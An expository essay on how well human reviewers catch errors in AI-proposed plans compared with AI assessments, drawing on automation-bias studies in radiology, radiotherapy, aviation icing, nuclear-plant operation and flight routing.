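# Overseeing AI that proposes action plans rather than assessments

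## What is different about reviewing a plan?

Many organisations have a person check an AI system's output before it takes effect. A radiologist reads scans that software has already marked, a dispatcher looks over a computed route, and a programmer reads a code change before it enters the product. This review works only if the person notices when the machine is wrong. Researchers have studied that problem since the automation of aircraft cockpits, mostly with machines that describe a situation. They have paid less attention to machines that propose what to do, and it is not obvious that review fails in the same way there.

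Hospitals use both AI that gives assessments and AI that proposes plans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers checked brain-artery scans from 20 cases for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall. They read each scan twice, once with AI marks and once without. Some of the marks were false. One, for example, was on a harmless funnel-shaped widening where a small artery branches off. For the scans with false marks, inexperienced readers gave 19 of 30 ratings as "unremarkable" without AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers gave 19 of 30 both times.

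In the second example, Wang, Yang and colleagues (*Real-Time AI-Based Radiotherapy Planning for Nasopharyngeal Carcinoma*, 2026) tested a system that plans radiation treatment for cancer of the space behind the nose. A physician first checks the outlines of the tumour and nearby organs on a new scan. The system then takes 3.5 minutes on average to compute how to deliver the dose, and a physician and a physicist review the plan and adjust it if necessary. They accepted 95% of the plans, for 242 patients in all, after a single round of optimisation. This acceptance rate measures how often the reviewers agreed with the system, but not how many bad plans they would have caught. Measuring that requires a *planted-error study*, in which researchers put known errors into outputs and count the share that reviewers find.

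The marked scan is an *assessment*, an AI output about what is true, such as a diagnosis, a label, an extracted value or a reported position. The radiation schedule is a *plan*, an AI output that proposes one or more actions. The *reviewer* is the person who may accept, change or reject either before it takes effect.

In medicine, AI that produces assessments is far more common than AI that proposes plans. Rowe, Stubbs and Rowe (2026), in *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States*, sorted the 1,357 entries on the US regulator's list of AI-enabled devices. Image and signal interpretation made up 57.5%, risk scores and alerts 28.0%, and treatment planning and support 7.7%. They counted software that outlines organs without producing a treatment plan as interpretation, which fits the definitions used here. The list counts new versions of a product separately,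 so the shares are rough.

### Where the machine stops

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives designers a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It divides the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. An AI that gives an assessment stops at the second stage, while one that proposes a plan goes on to the third. The *degree of automation* ranks how much of this work the machine does. It rises when the machine does more within a stage or moves on to a later one.

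| Setting | Gathering information | Analysing it | Selecting an action | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight routing | Weather, position, fuel | Conflict with a storm | Route around the storm | Crew or autopilot |
| Radiotherapy | Scans | Outlines of tumour and organs | Beam settings and dose | Treatment machine |
| Drug treatment | List of medicines | Discrepancies, interactions | Drug and dose, or a stop order | Nurse, patient or pump |
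| Surgical navigation | Scans, instrument tracking | Reported instrument position | Path or implant position | Surgeon, sometimes a robot |
| AI-written code | Code base, bug report | Likely cause of the fault | Code change | Merge and release |
| General-purpose agents | Request, files, web pages | Reading of what the user wants | List of steps | The agent itself |

A single job can include both assessment and planning. For reconciling a patient's medicine lists, *AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation* (2026) places collecting the data in the first stage, spotting discrepancies in the second, and deciding what to do about them in the third. Who carries out the plan also matters. According to *Convergence of need technology and culture driving the era of physical AI* (2026), with most surgical robots cleared in the United States, the surgeon still chooses and makes every movement.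 A surgeon who follows a computed path therefore has a chance to notice trouble along the way, unlike someone who approves an agent's plan and then leaves.

### How reviewers go wrong

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of searching and judging for oneself. *Automation*, Linda Skitka's report to NASA, describes two errors it can lead to. In an *omission error*, a person misses a problem because the machine did not point it out. In a *commission error*, a person follows the machine's wrong advice.

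In an experiment by Skitka, 80 students steered a simulated aircraft with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that conflicted with the instruments. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of these six instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

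Blind faith in the aid is a poor explanation for this. The students knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid was not, and they underestimated its reliability, putting it at about 81% when it was 94%. Overall, they also gave about 89 correct responses out of 100 with the aid, compared with 84 without it. But the aid reported events and recommended actions together, so the experiment cannot separate trust in its reports from trust in its recommendations.

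*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) distinguishes three causes of commission errors among people supervising a simulated life-support system. Some people did not check all the readings that would have exposed the wrong advice, some saw the contradiction but followed the advice anyway, and some called up the right readings but failed to take them in. Incomplete checking accounted for most of the errors in the earlier experiments that the paper reviews. This is a worry for plans because a plan usually takes more checking than a label.

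*Overreliance* means accepting an output that the reviewer should have rejected or changed. *Underreliance* means rejecting or reworking a sound output. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies and found that the most common measure of automation bias was agreement with wrong AI recommendations. Alberdi et al. (2009) are wary of the word "over-reliance" because it suggests a cause, and training people to rely less will not help if they missed the error for another reason. It is safest to use the word only to describe what happened, without assuming anything about the reviewer's state of mind.

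### Why plans might be harder to review

A person who checks a label can form their own answer and compare the two. This comparison is less informative for a plan, because several different plans may be acceptable. Radiotherapy plans vary in quality between planners, which *Autonomous radiotherapy planning via agentic orchestration* (Maniscalco, Park and colleagues, 2026) attributes to subjective planning strategies. A plan isn't necessarily wrong because the physicist reviewing it would have arranged the beams differently. Researchers have the same problem when they measure overreliance, because they need to know the right answers before they can count it.

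Goals also conflict. The system that Wang and colleagues built aims for about 70 gray (the unit of absorbed radiation dose) in the main tumour while keeping the spinal cord at or below 45 gray. It generates a set of *Pareto-optimal* dose distributions, meaning that none can be improved on one goal without getting worse on another, and picks one using priorities clinicians set beforehand. A reviewer who thinks the system gave up too much tumour dose to spare an organ is disagreeing about priorities, and the plan may contain no error.

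Steps in a plan also depend on each other. If an outline leaves out a strip of tumour, the treatment plan can fit the outline very well and still miss that strip. *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions* (2026) warns of outlining software that saves time but creates hidden target misses. A reviewer who checks each step only against the one before it will find nothing wrong.

Delayed results make plans even harder to review. A further examination can often settle whether a patient has an aneurysm, but a radiation plan may harm healthy tissue years later, and nobody ever sees how the same patient would have fared under a different plan. Reviewers of such plans therefore get little feedback to help them learn to recognize a bad one.

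Reviewers can edit a plan as well as accept or reject it. *Quality assurance for deep learning-based proton therapy planning in routine clinical use* (2026) cites one trial of automated planning in which 86% of prostate-cancer plans were clinically acceptable as generated, and another in which 86% of breast-cancer plans were acceptable after manual adjustment. Editing can fix a plan that has one bad step, but it can also cause a problem elsewhere in the plan, or keep the reviewer busy with details when the whole approach is wrong. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) think the approach is the main thing to judge when an AI system lays out its steps before a writing task. They work on *cognitive forcing functions*, interface steps that make the reviewer think about a specific question before going on, and they note that earlier research has mostly overlooked the review of plans.

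### Why they might be easier

People can test a plan before it takes effect. Programmers run tests on a code change, and a dispatcher can compute whether a route leaves enough fuel. For the radiotherapy plans, a second program recalculated the dose, and an imaging panel checked the beam during treatment. Every plan passed both checks. There are rarely comparable checks for a label on a scan, other than a second reader or another examination. A plan also shows its parts, so a reviewer can point to where it goes wrong.

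A test's value depends on how much it shares with the plan. An *independent check* does not rely on the reasoning or data that produced the plan, and most real checks are only partly independent. The dose recalculation can expose faulty arithmetic, but it uses the plan's tumour outline, so it would pass an otherwise flawless plan for the wrong target. Such an error is a *silent defect*, one that causes no failed test, alarm or other visible sign. Good tests remove the errors that do show such signs, so the reviewer is left with the silent ones and may trust the plan more.

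### A plan of 20 steps

Suppose the machine gets each step wrong 2% of the time, and the reviewer catches two thirds of the errors. A single judgement then slips through wrong with probability 0.02 × 1/3, or about 0.67%. A plan of 20 steps is sound only if no error survives in any of them. If the steps are independent, the chance that at least one error survives is

1 − (1 − 0.02 × 1/3)²⁰ ≈ 12.5%.

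To get back to 0.67% for the whole plan, the reviewer would have to catch more than 98% of the errors.

The same calculation applies to assessments, so a reviewer who checks 20 separate scan labels also has a 12.5% chance of approving at least one wrong one. But a wrong label usually affects only one patient, while a wrong step can ruin the whole plan.

The result changes a good deal when errors are correlated. Suppose all 20 steps rest on one premise, which is wrong 2% of the time, and every step is wrong when the premise is. Now only 2% of plans are faulty. If the reviewer still has a separate two-thirds chance of noticing each bad step, and noticing one is enough to stop the plan, almost no faulty plans get through. If the reviewer instead has a single two-thirds chance of noticing that the premise is wrong, and otherwise misses every error, the faulty plans that get through make up 0.67%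 of all plans. If the reviewer always shares the premise, the full 2% get through.

A reviewer who looks only at the whole makes one judgement per plan. Before review, about 33% of 20-step plans contain at least one error (1 − 0.98²⁰). Catching two thirds of those plans would leave 11% of all plans with an undetected error, slightly better than reviewing step by step, because a reviewer who spots one error sends back the whole plan, including any errors they missed. But the reviewer may not catch that many, since one bad step among 19 good ones is easy to overlook. If a quick look catches only a third of faulty plans, 22% of all plans get through with an error. It has to catch about 62% of faulty plans to match step-by-step review.

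### A hypothesis

The claim that reviewers let through more bad plans than bad assessments is still a hypothesis. A fair test would hold the error rate, the stakes, the time and the reviewer's skill constant, and vary only whether the machine describes the situation or proposes an action. The few studies that come close are some laboratory studies on the degree of automation, which a meta-analysis has since pooled, and an experiment on flight routing.

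Comparing separate studies can't show how reviewing a plan differs from reviewing an assessment, because results for assessments alone already vary so much. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms using suggested categories. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. In the aneurysm study, false marks had no effect on very experienced readers.

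Assessments also affect what people do. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents written breast-imaging cases with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. The residents decided what to do next themselves, but when the estimate was wrong, their correct choices fell from 84.0% to 67.3%. Correct classifications fell less, from 72.7% to 62.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out the same difficulty in European device law, which uses software's intended purpose to determine whether it informs a clinical decision or drives one, although its real influence depends on how people behave.

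There are also doubts about the four stages. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the human-factors researcher Kaber, agree that models built on human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems. The deciding factor could simply be how much effort checking takes. Romeo and Conti cite an earlier review that found people more likely to trust a machine too much when its work is harder to verify. If that effort is the main cause, a long diagnostic report could be riskier to review than a two-line code change with a good test.

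## Does wrong advice about what to do mislead more than a wrong reading of the situation?

Three experiments directly compare how much harm the two kinds of mistake do. In each, people did one task with an aid that was sometimes wrong. The aid described the situation in some conditions and recommended what to do in others.

Crocoll and Coury ran the first of these experiments in 1990. Their 32 participants had to identify aircraft, and received status information, a recommendation, both or neither. Wrong recommendations hurt performance more than wrong status information did. But each of the four conditions had only about eight people.

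Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, describe a more realistic experiment, which Sarter and Schroeder ran with 27 commercial pilots. Ice can build up on the wing or on the tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the back. Either can make an aircraft stall, but the two kinds of stall require nearly opposite recoveries. Each pilot flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator that reproduced the shaking of an iced aircraft. Eight approaches had ice on the wing, eight had ice on the tail, and four had none. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display showing where the ice was, and nine had a command display showing how to respond. The displayed information was right 70% of the time.

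Both displays improved the pilots' handling of the ice when the aid was right, but when it was wrong, pilots with either display did worse than those with no aid. The drop in performance was particularly large with the command display and when the type of icing was unfamiliar.

This is the most useful of the three comparisons because the two displays carried almost the same information. A pilot who knows where the ice is, and has learned both recoveries, also knows what to do. Wrong answers still did more harm when the display showed an instruction instead of the ice's location. One possible reason is that pilots with a status display must work out the response themselves, and may notice while doing so that the aircraft isn't behaving as it should. But with nine pilots in a group, a few of them could account for much of the difference.

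In the third experiment, by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), participants chose which targets to engage on a simulated battlefield. The aid either organised the relevant information or recommended a decision in one of three forms. When the aid was right 80% of the time, its mistakes reduced accuracy more with each form of recommendation than with information alone. When it was right only 60% of the time, the reductions were about equal. In another experiment on the same kind of task, unreliable recommendations also reduced accuracy more than unreliable information did.

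The results may differ between 80% and 60% because people who see an aid fail often start to check everything from it, whether it describes or recommends. If so, wrong recommendations become more dangerous than wrong descriptions once an aid is good enough for people to stop checking. Neither the icing experiment nor this one tested an aid that was right more than 80% of the time, so they don't show whether the gap grows further as aids become more reliable.

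Outside the laboratory, a wrong assessment can also lead directly to a wrong action. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, recall that during the 2003 Iraq War, the US Patriot missile system misclassified friendly aircraft as threats, its operators acted on that classification, and three aircrew died.

### Whether to recommend at all

The higher cost of wrong recommendations doesn't by itself mean that designers should avoid them, because right recommendations may also help more. Suppose an aid is wrong with probability *p*. Compared with a description, a recommendation brings an extra benefit *b* when it is right and an extra cost *c* when it is wrong. On average it is the better choice if

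(1 − *p*)*b* > *pc*, or equivalently *p* < *b*/(*b* + *c*).

If right recommendations add 5 points of accuracy and wrong ones take away an extra 20, recommending improves accuracy overall as long as the aid is wrong less than 20% of the time. These figures are invented, but they show why the answer depends on the setting. Similarly, Bragg and colleagues think a command display in the cockpit may be preferable when a pilot has to react at once, as in a stall, even if it is sometimes wrong. They favour the status display when a wrong action would have very severe consequences or when there is time to think.

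People often cite another cockpit experiment as evidence about wrong advice. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, studied how pilots used checklists in a simulated engine emergency. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, 75% of pilots shut down the engine that was not on fire when an automated checklist wrongly advised it, despite contrary cockpit indications, while 25% made the same error with a traditional checklist. The experiment compared two kinds of checklist, and no group got a wrong description of the engines instead of a wrong instruction, so we cannot tell from it which would have misled more pilots.

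In a 2010 review that Jovchevski and colleagues also cite, Parasuraman and Manzey report that automation bias tends to increase when aids recommend specific actions instead of just supporting analysis. The review draws largely on the same few experiments, so it shouldn't count as separate support.

### Pooling 18 experiments

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA is degree of automation), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the more general claim that the more of a task a machine does, the better people perform while it works and the worse they perform when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder. Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis, led by Onnasch, of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

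The original papers rarely reported effect sizes, so the meta-analysis used ranks. Within each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions by degree of automation and then by performance. Two conditions shared a performance rank if they did not differ by a statistically significant amount. The researchers then calculated *Kendall's tau*, which is +1 if every pair of conditions comes in the same order in both rankings and −1 if every pair is reversed.

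Suppose an experiment compares three degrees of automation, and people perform clearly better with the highest and equally well with the other two. In two of the three pairs, the higher degree goes with better performance, and the third pair is tied. With the usual correction for ties, tau is 2/√(3 × 2), or about 0.82.

Finally, the researchers averaged the taus, weighting each experiment equally, and tested whether the average differed from zero in the direction they expected. They did this separately for several outcomes, including *situation awareness*, which is how well people know what is going on in the system they supervise.

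| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |

The benefit of working automation is well supported, but the drawbacks are less certain. Two-sided tests would double the p-values to about 0.06 for performance after a breakdown and 0.10 for situation awareness, and neither would pass the usual threshold of 0.05. The averages also don't measure the size of an effect. A tau of −0.34 does not mean that performance fell by 34%, and a small but reliable drop counts as much as a disastrous one.

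In the six experiments most relevant to plans, the aid went from analysing information to selecting an action. The average tau in these experiments rose to +0.68 for performance with working automation and fell to −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and her co-authors concluded that harm is most likely when automation makes this shift. They suggest that choosing an action themselves helps people stay aware of the situation, much as people remember words better when they come up with them than when they only read them.

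The −0.90 is based on very little evidence, however. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, with taus of −0.82 and −1, and the same three researchers (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch) ran both. The six also include the aircraft identification, icing and battlefield experiments, but none of these produced a figure for breakdowns. The −0.90 therefore doesn't include their results on wrong advice, and the two sets of evidence have to be judged separately.

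In the meta-analysis, failure meant that the automation stopped working and people had to do its job by hand. A physicist reviewing a radiation plan for a slightly wrong target has to notice the error while the software is still running and the plan looks complete. Someone who plans well by hand might still miss the error, and someone who spots it might be unable to draw up a better plan. The meta-analysis's results are more relevant to what happens after a plan is rejected, when a person who has only reviewed plans for years may have to make one.

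The meta-analysis counted following wrong advice only as one of several signs of poor situation awareness. Six experiments compared systems that assess the situation with systems that recommend action, and three of them had data on situation awareness. One found that it was lower when the system recommended action, and the other two found no effect.

One of the remaining 12 experiments also casts doubt on a single boundary. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, had 30 people do a control task with various divisions of labour between person and computer. When the computer chose among the options, people had a lower workload and higher situation awareness, although performance improved only slightly. Leaving the computer to carry out the actions, however, hurt recovery from a failure.

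Endsley and Kaber also let the person and the computer come up with options jointly, which led to significantly worse performance than when either did so alone. This is a reason to be cautious about review tools that ask people to add their own alternatives to a machine's plan. But people in the experiment were controlling a changing situation, and a reviewer with an afternoon to compare their own plan with the machine's might benefit from having both.

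### Does this apply to professionals?

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that the meta-analysis can guide the design of complex workplaces. By their count, only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students, and one of those gave military personnel a task unrelated to their expertise. They list the results of these four experiments alongside one of their own and see little evidence that more automation harms performance or awareness.

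This is a good objection to the pooled averages, but it is weaker against the claim about wrong advice, because one of the four studies is the icing experiment. Its only entry in the list is a tau of +1 for performance with working automation. The list omits the harm that wrong commands did because the meta-analysis had not recorded it. So the best direct evidence that wrong recommendations mislead more than wrong descriptions comes from professionals in a realistic simulator, the kind of study that Jamieson and Skraaning ask for.

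In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews followed operating procedures using a computer system with four settings, from manual to highly automated. While each crew tested the plant's pressure relief system, a relief valve stuck open, and the crew was supposed to close off the line with a second valve. The fault caused trouble again later, when the plant suffered a disturbance and then shut down automatically. Situation awareness went up with the degree of automation, but the researchers found no effect on how well crews dealt with the fault.

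Wickens and colleagues reply that this was not a proper test, mainly because a valve failed rather than the computer system. A system that helps crews manage faults may well improve their response to a fault, as long as the system itself works. They add that the experiment had no measure of routine performance, and that eight crews per condition may be too few to detect a difference. They also criticise the measure of situation awareness, which tested whether operators knew which plant readings were important. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Finally, the operators reported feeling more out of the loop as automation increased.

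Jamieson and Skraaning maintain their position in their reply, *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). With data from two more scenarios, their test had a power of 0.94, and they still found no significant effect on response time or task performance. They also think the operators' ratings need careful interpretation, since people may rate a new system poorly because they aren't used to it.

The larger dataset largely addresses the complaint about the number of crews, but not the complaint about what failed. The stuck valve halted the automated procedure because the conditions for its next step were not met. But the system never recommended a wrong step, so the crews had no bad plan to catch. The experiment is evidence that automation can leave professionals at least as aware as before, but it did not test whether they would follow a faulty procedure.

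Professionals may well review an aid's output differently from students. In most laboratory studies the aid fails at random, so participants can learn how often it is wrong but not when. Someone who uses the same system for years may learn which cases it handles badly and check those more closely. This would help them catch familiar errors but not new ones, which is consistent with the icing experiment, where wrong information did the most harm in unfamiliar conditions.

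### Checking AI output today

The experiments described so far all predate today's AI systems. A recent and much larger one deals only with assessments, but it helps explain why people let errors through. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each table came with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted, such as a company's direct emissions in 2020, and the workers had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had written the values themselves, copying the kinds of error that language models make in this task.

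The researchers randomly varied three things. The first three values were either all correct or all wrong. Half the workers could earn a bonus for high accuracy. Half the workers had to type in the correct value whenever they flagged an error, while the others only had to flag it. The researchers scored the last seven tables, four of which had wrong values.

Workers who had a duty to correct flagged fewer values, missed more of the errors and raised fewer false alarms than those who did not. They were slightly more accurate (68% against 66%), but this difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for the workers' characteristics and the time they spent. Neither the bonus nor the first three values made a meaningful difference.

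Accuracy hardly changed, but this is not very reassuring because accuracy gives missed errors and false alarms equal weight, and in medicine or aviation a missed error is usually much worse. The effect on accuracy also depends on how common errors are. More than half of the scored values were wrong, far more than in most systems that organisations use. If only 2% were wrong, fewer false alarms would raise accuracy even if workers missed many more of the errors.

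This result probably matters more for plans than for labels. A worker who flagged a wrong emissions value had to find one number in a table. A clinician who turns down a treatment plan may have to ask for a new one and delay the treatment, and a programmer who rejects a code change may have to write it. If having to type a number makes people flag less, having to replace a whole plan could discourage them much more. Beck and colleagues did not test this, and a crowdworker paid a small fixed sum has different motives from a clinician. But the result suggests that reviewers might let more bad plans through because rejecting them is more work, rather than because recommendations are more persuasive.

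How often workers caught an error depended heavily on its type. They caught 82% of values with a wrong digit or similar slip and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category in the table, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for what counts as a valid figure. Only 21% correctly judged a value that was right, but that they could recognize as right only if they knew about two ways of accounting for purchased electricity. Differences this large within one simple task could easily distort a comparison of plans and assessments. If the plans happened to contain conceptual errors and the assessments contained slips, the plans would seem harder to review because of the type of error rather than because they were plans.

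People with a more favourable attitude to AI missed more errors. Attitude predicted missed errors better than age, sex or ethnicity did, but the researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, so something else about these people may explain the link. Workers spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong values and 55 on correct ones, so the time they took didn't show whether they had noticed an error.

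### Decisions and creations

A second large source of evidence offers at most weak support for plans. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments in which people worked with AI, and compared each combination with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. On average the combination did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations. The loss was 0.27 in decision tasks. Creation tasks showed a gain of 0.19, but it was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks.

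The distinction between decision and creation tasks in this analysis does not match the one between assessments and plans. In decision tasks, people choose from a fixed set of options, which includes both diagnosing a patient and picking a treatment from a list. Creation tasks have open-ended products, such as a text or an image. In many of them the person shapes the product together with the AI, while a reviewer usually receives a finished plan and has to judge it.

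The comparison also leaves out how often people accept wrong outputs. A programmer working with an AI may write better code on average than either would alone, yet still approve most of the AI's serious mistakes. A more useful finding for review is that combinations did better than either partner when the person was the stronger of the two, and worse when the AI was. People who are less accurate than a system may override it when it is right and follow it when it is wrong. This could happen as easily with a plan as with a diagnosis.

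### How far the difference is established

The direct experiments all suggest that a wrong recommendation does more harm than a wrong description, at least when the aid is usually right. This is some evidence for the hypothesis about plans, but the experiments are few and small, and only one used professionals. The pooled results add less support than they appear to, because they mostly concern people who have lost their automation entirely.

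The recommendations were also very simple. A command to recover from a stall is a one-step plan, and the pilot has seconds to act on it. None of these experiments gave people a plan with many connected steps and enough time to examine it, and none held constant the effort needed to check the output. The extra harm could come from the advice being about action, or just from people having one less step to think through themselves. Pilots who have to judge an entire route around a storm are evaluating something much closer to a real plan.

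## How does a suggested route change the way a pilot plans?

A crew with a storm ahead can pass on either side of it, turn early or late, and climb or descend. Each choice affects fuel, arrival time, comfort and safety. *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, tested how pilots' planning changes when a computer suggests a route. *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) analyses the same experiment.

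The 30 pilots came from eight major airlines and had flown an average of 9,300 hours as commercial pilots. After about 90 minutes of training, each pilot rerouted four flights, always in the same order, while thinking aloud. They could display the current weather, a one-hour forecast, the winds, and the airways between waypoints on a map of the United States. For any route, the computer calculated the fuel, the arrival time, and the most economical altitudes.

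Ten pilots, the sketching group, had to draw their own routes by clicking waypoints one at a time. Ten more, the on-request group, could also set limits on turbulence and rain and have the computer find the shortest route within them. The last ten, the automatic group, had both tools and also saw a suggested route as soon as they opened a case, one that avoided all the turbulence and rain in the forecast. The groups differed only in how much of the search the computer could do for them.

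| Pilots out of ten who ... | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: worked out more than one route | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Case 1: chose the computer's route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Case 2: chose the slower southern route | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Case 3: worked out routes in both directions | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Case 3: chose the route between two storm cells | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Case 4: chose the shorter northern route | 5 | 5 | 7 |

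In case 1, all 30 pilots passed north of a line of thunderstorms on the way from Portland to the Chicago area. The computer's route saved fuel by turning towards the destination early, close to the edge of the storm. Of the 20 pilots who could get this route from the computer, 18 chose it. In the sketching group, only two chose it, and six stayed farther north. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.004), although all of these routes were reasonable.

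The think-aloud records suggest a reason. Pilots who were sketching had to zoom in to pick the next waypoint. At that scale they could see how close the shorter leg came to the storm, and those who went farther north talked about what would happen if the storm moved. Pilots with a complete route from the computer mostly looked at it on the national map, checked the fuel and time, and found nothing wrong. Half of the automatic group never displayed the airways. Pilots who had asked for the route accepted it as often as those who got it unasked, so the difference probably came from judging a finished route.

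The researchers made a similar mistake. They had predicted that suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but they only realised this could happen in case 1 after they saw the results.

### A route between two storm cells

The bad suggestion came in case 3, on a flight from Cheyenne, Wyoming, to San Antonio, Texas. Scattered thunderstorms lay in the way, some with tops at 43,000 feet, and the aircraft could climb no higher than 33,000. The computer suggested an eastern route that avoided all forecast rain and turbulence, but it ran between two large, severe storm cells and passed very close to where an intense cell was forecast. Summer thunderstorms in Texas are notoriously changeable, and the two cells could have grown and merged. The computer treated a narrow gap as clear air because it searched as if the forecast were certain. The researchers picked this case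 because they knew the suggestion would be poor.

If a pilot allowed light turbulence and light rain, the computer found a western route instead, which the researchers considered much more reasonable. The more cautious-sounding limits, no turbulence and no rain, produced the more dangerous plan. The automatic group knew which limits the computer had used, but to see the better route they had to relax those limits or draw it themselves.

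One of the ten pilots in the sketching group (10%) chose the eastern route, compared with three of ten (30%) in the on-request group and four of ten (40%) in the automatic group. Smith and colleagues stress that the automatic design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan as sketching did, but this compares four pilots with one. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.30 for that difference, meaning that if the suggestion had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about three times in ten. The researchers would have needed more than 30 pilots in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 10% and 40%.

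The pilots reached case 3 after two cases in which the computer suggested sound routes. That order may have made them less wary, but it is also realistic, since airlines are unlikely to buy software that often suggests bad routes.

### How pilots came to accept it

Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group looked for alternatives, working out routes on both sides of the storms. That was more than in either of the other groups (p < 0.022).

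One of the nine first compared the fuel and time of the suggested route with those of the original, before looking at the weather. He then sketched a western route. The forecast for its last third included moderate turbulence up to 29,000 feet, so he dropped that route and took the suggested one. But in the debriefing he said he would prefer the western route. Several others in his group went through the same steps.

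These pilots rejected the alternative because of a single drawback, without weighing the two routes as a whole. They may have been able to fix that drawback. A pilot in the on-request group also found moderate turbulence on a western route he had drawn, but he avoided it by raising the altitude of that leg and eventually chose that route.

The turbulence forecast was also a poor way to compare the two routes. The computer had chosen the eastern route because it avoided all forecast turbulence, so checking it against the same forecast was not an independent test. The eastern route was bound to pass, while any route a pilot drew might fail. It would have been more useful to ask what would happen to each route if the forecast was wrong, but the researchers saw no sign that these pilots asked this about the eastern route.

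After rejecting their own route, the pilots saw no other plausible option and returned to the computer's, which they had never tested as hard as their own. An observer might have thought they were reviewing the computer's suggestion carefully, since they spent time on the problem, opened several displays and drew a competing route.

For this reason, Layton and colleagues call "overreliance" too shallow a label, and Alberdi et al. raise a similar objection. The word implies blind trust, but most of the group did not trust the computer blindly. If warned to trust it less, such pilots might only draw another alternative and again reject it for a single drawback. They might gain more from a prompt to imagine the storm 50 miles from its forecast position.

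### What pilots missed on their own

Pilots also made mistakes when they planned without a suggestion. In case 2, a solid line of storms blocked the route from Oakland to Joliet, Illinois. There were tailwinds to the north and headwinds to the south, but the southern part of the line looked smaller, so going south seemed quicker. Four of the ten pilots in the sketching group went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three pilots in the group never opened the wind map.

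In the on-request group, seven pilots did not open the wind map either, but nine of the ten still went north. The computer accounts for wind when it calculates fuel, and it offered the northern route. Pilots who took that route without checking the wind got a good plan without knowing why it was good. The suggestion made up for their omission, but they could not have noticed an error in how the computer handled the wind.

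Planning by hand did not reliably prevent bad routes in case 3 either. One pilot in the sketching group flew all the way around the eastern side of the storms and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed. Another arrived at the computer's risky route on his own. At each waypoint he picked whichever next leg looked best, and he never compared the eastern route as a whole with a western one. He also mistakenly checked the forecast instead of the current weather for the start of the flight, and the forecast showed storms there that had not yet formed. Like the pilot in the automatic group, he said afterwards that the western route was better, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain either man's choice.

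The evidence for the benefit is about as weak as the evidence for the harm. Four pilots in the sketching group went south and none in the automatic group did, a difference with a p-value of about 0.09. Layton and colleagues report a significant difference across all three groups (p < 0.044), but that result also depends on only five pilots who chose the southern route.

A rough calculation shows how the two effects might balance. Suppose a good suggestion saves 40% of pilots from wasting 3% of their fuel, as in case 2. The average saving is 1.2% of one flight's fuel. Suppose a bad suggestion leads an extra 30% of pilots to fly between storm cells, as in case 3, and that this costs as much on average as the fuel for ten flights, once injuries and damage are included. The average loss is then three flights' worth of fuel. Suggestions are worthwhile overall if the share of bad ones, *p*, satisfies

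*p* < 0.012/(0.012 + 3) ≈ 0.4%,

or about one in 250. The cost of ten flights' fuel is invented and the percentages come from small groups, so the threshold itself means little. But when a good suggestion saves only a little fuel, even rare dangerous ones can outweigh the savings.

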